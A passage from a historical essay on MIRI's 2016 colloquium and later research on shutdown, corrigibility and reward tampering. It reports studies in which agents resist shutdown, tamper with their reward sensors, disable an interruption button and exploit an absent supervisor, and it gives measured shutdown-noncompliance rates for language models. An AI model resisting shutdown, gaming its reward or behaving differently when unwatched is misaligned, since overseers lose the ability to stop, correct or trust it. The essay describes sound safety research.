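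Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues proposed a partial safeguard in 2017. The robot follows orders for a while and checks whether its model predicts them. If the model predicts them badly, the robot obeys from then on. Carey replied that a robot which cannot tell two actions apart could pass this test and still always do the worse one. In the same 2017 work, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues also argued against demanding perfect obedience, because a robot with a good model of an imperfect person can serve her better by acting on her underlying preferences than by following her literal orders.

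In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that games of this kind are mainly a tool for analysis, and that building current systems as solutions to them would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough. That seems right, since the theorems are valid but most of the difficulty lies in meeting their conditions.

### Later work on shutdown

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where a person and a robot each have information the other lacks. A perfectly rational person may switch the robot off because she lacks a fact that it has, and from the robot's position her decision is much like an error. Even a robot that shares her goals can then have a reason to act without asking her.

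Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (February 2026) drops uncertainty as the source of deference. His agent has five separate goals: deferring to people, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. He weights them so that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. In the one-step game the agent therefore always waits for the human, even if she often makes mistakes. But each move in the model comes labeled as waiting, bypassing her or shutting down, while a real system would have to recognize which of its many possible actions bypass her.

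The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes agents that have no preference between longer and shorter runs. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes, these agents would not need uncertainty about their goals either. The original approach has also progressed. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), AssistanceZero was the first scalable method for solving assistance games, and it gave effective help in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

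Researchers can now test shutdown on deployed language models, which do not work like CIRL robots. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded programming sessions and gave seven models a way to check that the requests were genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate of any model, at 11.7%. When Claude Fable 5 had no way to check the requests, its failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%.

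These are ordinary coding tasks, where finishing the job does no harm. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, had already argued that resistance in such tasks is weak evidence about what a system would do if continuing would cause a catastrophe. He also argues that the technical remedies make systems perform much worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had found a loss of performance in their own model.

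### Everitt on reward as evidence

A system that learns what people want can also go wrong by tampering with the evidence it learns from. Tom Everitt, a doctoral student at the Australian National University, studied wireheading, in which an agent that learns from rewards tampers with its reward signal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but could instead make its sensor always report 1.

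In value reinforcement learning, the reward is only evidence about an unknown utility function, which scores states of the world. This alone does not stop an agent from tampering with its sensor. Suppose the chess agent thinks there is a 2/3 chance that losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 chance that it is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report 1, and it will then conclude from the reading that losing was good.

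Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict what the agent may do. The agent makes two predictions about each state s. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will show reward r, and C(r | s) is the probability that the true utility function gives r, according to the agent's current beliefs. It may take an action only if the two probabilities are equal for every r in every state the action could lead to. After the tampering, the agent is certain that the sensor will show 1, but it gives only a 1/3 chance that losing is really worth 1, so the rule forbids the action. With an untampered sensor, losing has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

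The agent can still learn from what it observes. For example, deciding to look in the fridge should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The designer also does not have to list the actions that count as tampering. Hadfield-Menell criticized hand-written penalties for requiring such a list.

The paper includes a toy experiment with 20 states, made from five situations and four sensor settings. One sensor setting always showed the maximum reward of 3, and an ordinary RL agent always chose it. The restricted agent avoided it, and under most parameter settings the rule left it only states with an honest sensor. The experiment confirms that the algebra works, but it is far from a practical system, since the agent could pick its state directly, took only one action and received one reward. The designer also has to make B and C agree whenever the sensor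 is honest, and the paper gives no general method for doing this.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) replaced this setup with a broader one that covers many steps. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the human feedback that trains it, and the information it receives, for example by gluing a picture in front of a camera. Each case is drawn as a diagram of causes and effects. An agent has an incentive to tamper with something if a causal path runs from its actions through that thing to its reward. Each remedy removes that path by changing the agent's objective.

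### Other approaches to goals and learning

Jan Leike, who had recently joined FHI, spoke about the theory of agents in unknown environments that they can only partly observe and where some mistakes are permanent. In such environments it is hard to say how much an agent should explore, or even what it means for an agent to be optimal. He aimed to understand these problems and the shortcomings of the theory, and did not offer practical algorithms.

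Bas Steunebrink wanted agents to learn values gradually, through teaching and testing, from information that may be inconsistent or incomplete. He expected "a long road" before this worked. Jaan Altosaar spoke about variational inference, which approximates difficult probability calculations by turning them into optimization problems.

Stuart Armstrong, who spoke in the fourth week, looked for ways to make an AI safe without requiring it to have the right values. He discussed systems designed to have little effect on the world, systems whose goals concern only a virtual world of their own, and the uses and limits of indifference. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists indifference and uncertainty as separate ways to stop an agent resisting shutdown, so Armstrong and Hadfield-Menell were working on different solutions to the same problem.

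### Critch and programs that read each other's code

The fourth week was about agents that interact with other agents. Stefano Albrecht observed that an agent often chooses among several models of another agent without checking whether any of them is right. He presented a statistical test that lets the agent check this during the interaction. Carey's faulty robot has a similar weakness, since it doesn't account for the possibility that its own reward function is wrong.

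Andrew Critch of MIRI considered the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1. Critch's players are programs that can read each other's source code before they choose.

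In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies get 2 each, and no other program can exploit them. But this criterion is fragile, as Critch noted in the abstract that MIRI published. Renaming one variable in one copy makes both programs defect, and two teams that independently wrote equally cooperative programs would not benefit from it.

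Each program would do better to work out what the other will do. A program that simulates its opponent may never finish, because the opponent may be simulating it in turn. Patrick LaVictoire, Mihály Bárász and others instead proposed a program that searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. It defects against a program that always defects, since no such proof exists.

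When two of these programs meet, each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can carry out this reasoning from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

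This argument assumes the programs have unlimited time to search. A real program has to stop at some maximum proof length k, and the ordinary theorem does not guarantee a proof that short. Critch proved a version for limited searches. Under suitable conditions, a single proof covers all sufficiently large values of k. Applying it to a particular k adds little more than the symbols needed to write that number down, so if k is large enough, the proof fits within the limit. Programs with quite different code can therefore cooperate without being open to exploitation. But other programs must be able to reason about their code, and nobody knows how to prove such things about a large neural network from its weights.

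Michael Wellman spoke about financial markets, where algorithms already did a large share of the trading. He thought that designing and regulating markets with AI traders could teach people how to handle autonomous agents elsewhere. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a much broader survey that Wellman co-authored, distinguishes three kinds of failure: agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete may collude. Even if each agent has the right goals for its owner, agents can come into conflict when their owners' interests clash. Collusion is also a risk for Critch's approach, since programs that can prove they will cooperate could use that ability to keep prices high.

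## What followed, from June 2016 to 2026

The colloquium produced mostly conversation. According to MIRI's August 2016 recap, the workshop on preference specification drew "the most excitement and activity". Hadfield-Menell's talk and the paper on CIRL inspired much of the discussion during the program. Participants discussed corrigibility in terms of the value of information to the robot, the idea behind Hadfield-Menell's theorems. Leike and Everitt led work on the theory of CIRL and other games in which the agent cannot see its reward. Others discussed agents that manipulate the source of their reward, either a person or a learned model of a person.

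### Ideas from the workshops

Some participants looked to complexity theory for a way a powerful AI could justify its beliefs to people. In an interactive proof, a prover with great computing power convinces a much weaker checker by answering questions the checker chooses at random. Suppose a color-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then brings them out again and asks a friend whether he did. If the balls were identical, the friend could only guess, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty right answers, the man has strong reason to believe that the balls differ, though he still cannot see the difference.

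A related technique, the probabilistically checkable proof, is written so that a checker who reads only a few random places will probably catch any error. Either technique might help with the enormous proofs Dietterich mentioned. But both give people confidence in a conclusion without helping them understand it, and both apply only to statements with an exact mathematical form, which "this plan is good for people" does not have.

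In 2018 Christiano, with Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, proposed training two AI systems to debate in front of a human judge. They supported the idea with an analogy to interactive proofs. MIRI did not name the people who discussed such proofs in 2016, so there is no evidence that the debate proposal came from the workshops.

MIRI also reported some progress in clarifying how to train systems that explain an AI's work to its overseers, the "informed oversight" problem on Taylor's list. Other discussions, including one on logical counterfactuals, belonged to the older agent foundations program. Suppose a program always outputs "left" when given a certain input. To determine whether this is the best choice, it has to work out what would happen if it output "right". But that output is mathematically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. MIRI reported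 "new insights" and new formalisms on this problem without describing them, so it is hard to tell how much the participants achieved.

### The safety environments for OpenAI Gym

Participants built one concrete product together, a set of test environments for OpenAI Gym, a free collection of simulated tasks for RL agents that OpenAI had released in April 2016. MIRI names six participants who helped develop the environments: Rafael Cosman, Owain Evans, Sune Jakobsen, Stuart Armstrong, Tom Everitt and David Krueger. Christiano, Taylor, Chris Olah of Google Brain and Amodei helped start the work through ideas and conversation. Christiano and Taylor spoke at the colloquium, but MIRI did not say whether Olah or Amodei attended.

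Some of the environments tested interruptibility, meaning whether an agent that people sometimes stop will learn to avoid being stopped, or to seek it. Others tested semi-supervised learning, in which the agent sees its reward only some of the time but its score depends on everything it does. This imitates a human supervisor who can check only a small part of a system's work. An agent that ignored the steps without a visible reward would learn slowly. A better agent works out which observable signs go with a high reward and learns from those as well, but it may rely on a sign that stops being accurate, such as a floor that looks clean because the dirt is under the rug.

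In its July newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute reprinted, MIRI asked for help with building more environments and running experiments on the existing ones. On 25 January 2018 OpenAI removed the safety environments from Gym, along with several other groups of tasks, because it was not maintaining them. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a separate set of environments for agents that must respect safety constraints while learning.

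A much broader test suite had appeared by then. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built small worlds on grids of at most ten by ten cells to illustrate eight safety problems. They wrote that the Gym tasks covered only interruptibility and oversight, and used only one simulated system, a cart that balances a pole. They left out oversight and reward learning because these were hard to express as gridworlds, so their suite had no direct successor to Gym's semi-supervised tasks.

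Each gridworld has a visible reward, which trains the agent, and a hidden performance score, which measures what the designers want. In the off-switch world, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. The direct route passes through a cell that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends after 100 steps. A detour crosses a button that disables this interruption.

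Suppose the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour 12. On the direct route, the agent gets 42 points if it is not interrupted and −100 if it is, an average of −29. The detour always gives it 38, so an agent that maximizes reward takes the detour and presses the button. The hidden score counts only the episodes without an interruption. The direct route then scores 42 and the detour 38, so the safe agent takes the direct route and does not press the button.

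Leike and colleagues tried two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow. A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow was indifferent to interruptions, as Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind had predicted in 2016 for programs of its type, because it estimates the value of each action separately. When the interruption replaced the move "left" with "up", Rainbow recorded that "up" had led nowhere, and its estimate for "left" stayed the same. This worked only after the researchers changed the program to learn from the action that took place instead of the one it had chosen, a detail that an engineer could easily get wrong.

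In another world, taking a shortcut brings a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Both programs took the shortcut whenever the supervisor was away. Neither had a way to pursue a score it could not observe, so their failure shows how these problems arise but is little evidence of how hard they are to solve.

Leike and Everitt both worked on the gridworlds, and Everitt had helped with the Gym environments, so he may have drawn on that experience. Leike and colleagues credit Max Harms and others at MIRI with helping to develop the absent-supervisor world. But they treat the Gym tasks as narrower earlier work and do not describe their suite as a continuation of it. DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* places the suite in a recent shift towards empirical testing, and cites a different work, the June 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", as an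 example of that shift.

### The organizers' verdict and the costs

MIRI was pleased with the colloquium and said in its recap that the event had started some new collaborations, as well as conversations between researchers who had never spoken or had only talked remotely. The only collaboration it named was the work on Gym. Attendees gave positive feedback but thought the event would have benefited from more structure, understandably, since the program left Mondays and Tuesdays almost empty. MIRI planned to make future events shorter and more focused, like its earlier research workshops.

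According to a MIRI (2016) newsletter, the first workshop on machine learning after the colloquium covered environmental goals, impact measures and mild optimization. All three are among the eight problems on Taylor's list. By March 2017 there had been three such workshops. In August 2016 MIRI said it "might run more events like CSRBAI", but in the following year's review it gave academic outreach events a lower priority than before.

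The colloquium also took time away from research. MIRI said that writing and coordinating with other researchers, including through the colloquium and the visit to FHI, had taken up "large portions" of the first half of 2016. Its executive director, Nate Soares, was looking forward to a few uninterrupted months of research.

MIRI rated its 2016 progress on error tolerance "limited", the same rating it had given for 2015, and described the work as still very preliminary, so the colloquium should not be blamed for the slow progress. Soares counted the time spent writing papers and proposals among the year's main errors, but not the time spent with visitors. MIRI's largest advance of 2016, logical induction, came in its older program. It is a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them.

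The colloquium contributed to MIRI's research in at least one area. MIRI counted its discussion and criticism of Hadfield-Menell's approach to corrigibility as part of its 2016 work on error tolerance, and planned to publish more on it in 2017. Ryan Carey, who had joined MIRI as an assistant research fellow in September 2016, published his paper on the faulty robot in 2017. But MIRI might well have studied the proposal without the talk, since it was already working with Russell on a grant for corrigibility research.

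It is unclear whether the colloquium brought MIRI any new recruits. Abram Demski attended and then accepted a research fellowship, but he was already a MIRI research associate who had contributed to its papers, and he also took part in its Summer Fellows program in June. MIRI says it found one full-time and two part-time researchers through the 2015 edition of that program.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI

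In September 2016, less than three months after the colloquium ended, the Open Philanthropy Project gave MIRI $500,000, the institute's largest grant up to then. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, but it had "strong reservations" about the research and published its reasons for not giving more.

MIRI had submitted five recent results from the agent foundations program, and Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers and eight outside academics do most of the reviewing. One of its staff also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, a prospect that looks much more likely now than it did then.

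One argument for giving MIRI something was uncertainty, since few people were qualified to judge the research. Another was that MIRI had described the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's in detail as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested. Open Philanthropy also expected the grant to increase the number of technical researchers in the field and the variety of their approaches. Christiano, one of the four advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy thought this might be because he had considered the subject for longest. It had asked for results by newer staff partly because he might have been involved in older results.

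Open Philanthropy's reservations included that MIRI had only limited engagement with mainstream academia and, apart from Taylor, very little practical experience of machine learning. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. Open Philanthropy did not assess the colloquium, but the event was an attempt to improve MIRI's relations with academics and AI researchers, and it had evidently not been enough to remove the concern.

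Soares replied for the institute (MIRI, 2016). He called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable and said that the remaining disagreements would need longer conversations. He had predicted most of what the reviewers would say, though without much confidence. His main counterargument was that two of the papers they thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction, which was still unpublished. He suggested that the reviewers may not have seen the papers' value because MIRI had explained them badly, or because their importance was hard to judge from the papers alone. This defense had some success. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, citing a very positive outside review of logical induction as one reason.

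### Other events that built the field

The colloquium was one of several efforts in 2016 and early 2017 to bring more researchers, institutions and money into AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out on 21 June, four days after the closing dinner. It was written by Amodei, Olah, Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, John Schulman and Dan Mané, most of whom worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, neither of which had speakers at the colloquium. The paper presented safety as a set of practical problems in machine learning, such as avoiding side effects and exploring safely, and suggested experiments on them. Three of its authors had contributed ideas to the Gym environments. Since the paper must have been nearly finished when the colloquium opened, the paper and the colloquium probably both drew on discussions already under way.

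Later that summer, the Open Philanthropy Project gave Russell $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as MIRI reported in its newsletter. This was about eleven times the grant MIRI received in September. Unlike the colloquium, the center could employ researchers and train doctoral students for years. Russell had led safety research with his own students and grants before the colloquium, so the center's existence is not evidence of the event's influence.

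In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a larger conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers met with company leaders, economists, lawyers and philosophers. The conference produced 23 principles for the development of AI, covering research funding, ethics and long-term risks. This range of topics made it more like the 2015 Puerto Rico conference than CSRBAI's three weeks of technical talks.

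MIRI had already noticed in August 2016 that the subject was becoming "(relatively) mainstream". It welcomed this, but argued that academia and industry had little incentive to work on the most long-term and poorly understood parts of the problem, and that almost nobody would do so without MIRI.

### The speakers and the hosts in later years

Several of the younger speakers went on to senior positions in AI safety. Leike moved to DeepMind within months of the colloquium and to OpenAI in 2021. From 2023 he jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling systems more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024, saying publicly that OpenAI had come to put new products ahead of safety, and joined Anthropic. Christiano went to OpenAI in 2017 and led its work on language model alignment. He left in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In April 2024 the US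 government named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. Everitt stayed at DeepMind and continued to research agents' incentives. Hadfield-Menell became a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2021.

None of these careers began at the colloquium. Christiano had published on alignment for years and was already advising Open Philanthropy, and Leike and Everitt had known each other at the Australian National University. The older speakers had even less to gain from the colloquium. Dietterich was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Selman and Rossi, who later held the same office, had long been prominent in the field. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell presented his three principles to a wider public in much the same form as in his keynote.

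Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI, one of the hosts, from hiring and raising funds in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. MIRI, the other host, moved away from open academic exchange. In 2018 it decided to keep most of its new research private by default, and at the end of 2020 it said that the main line of research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and communication before technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

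MIRI replaced the colloquium format with shorter workshops within a few months, and neither host is known to have held a second series. Researchers continued to study some of the colloquium's questions after FHI closed, and in 2026 they were still publishing new proofs and experiments on whether an AI system will let people switch it off.
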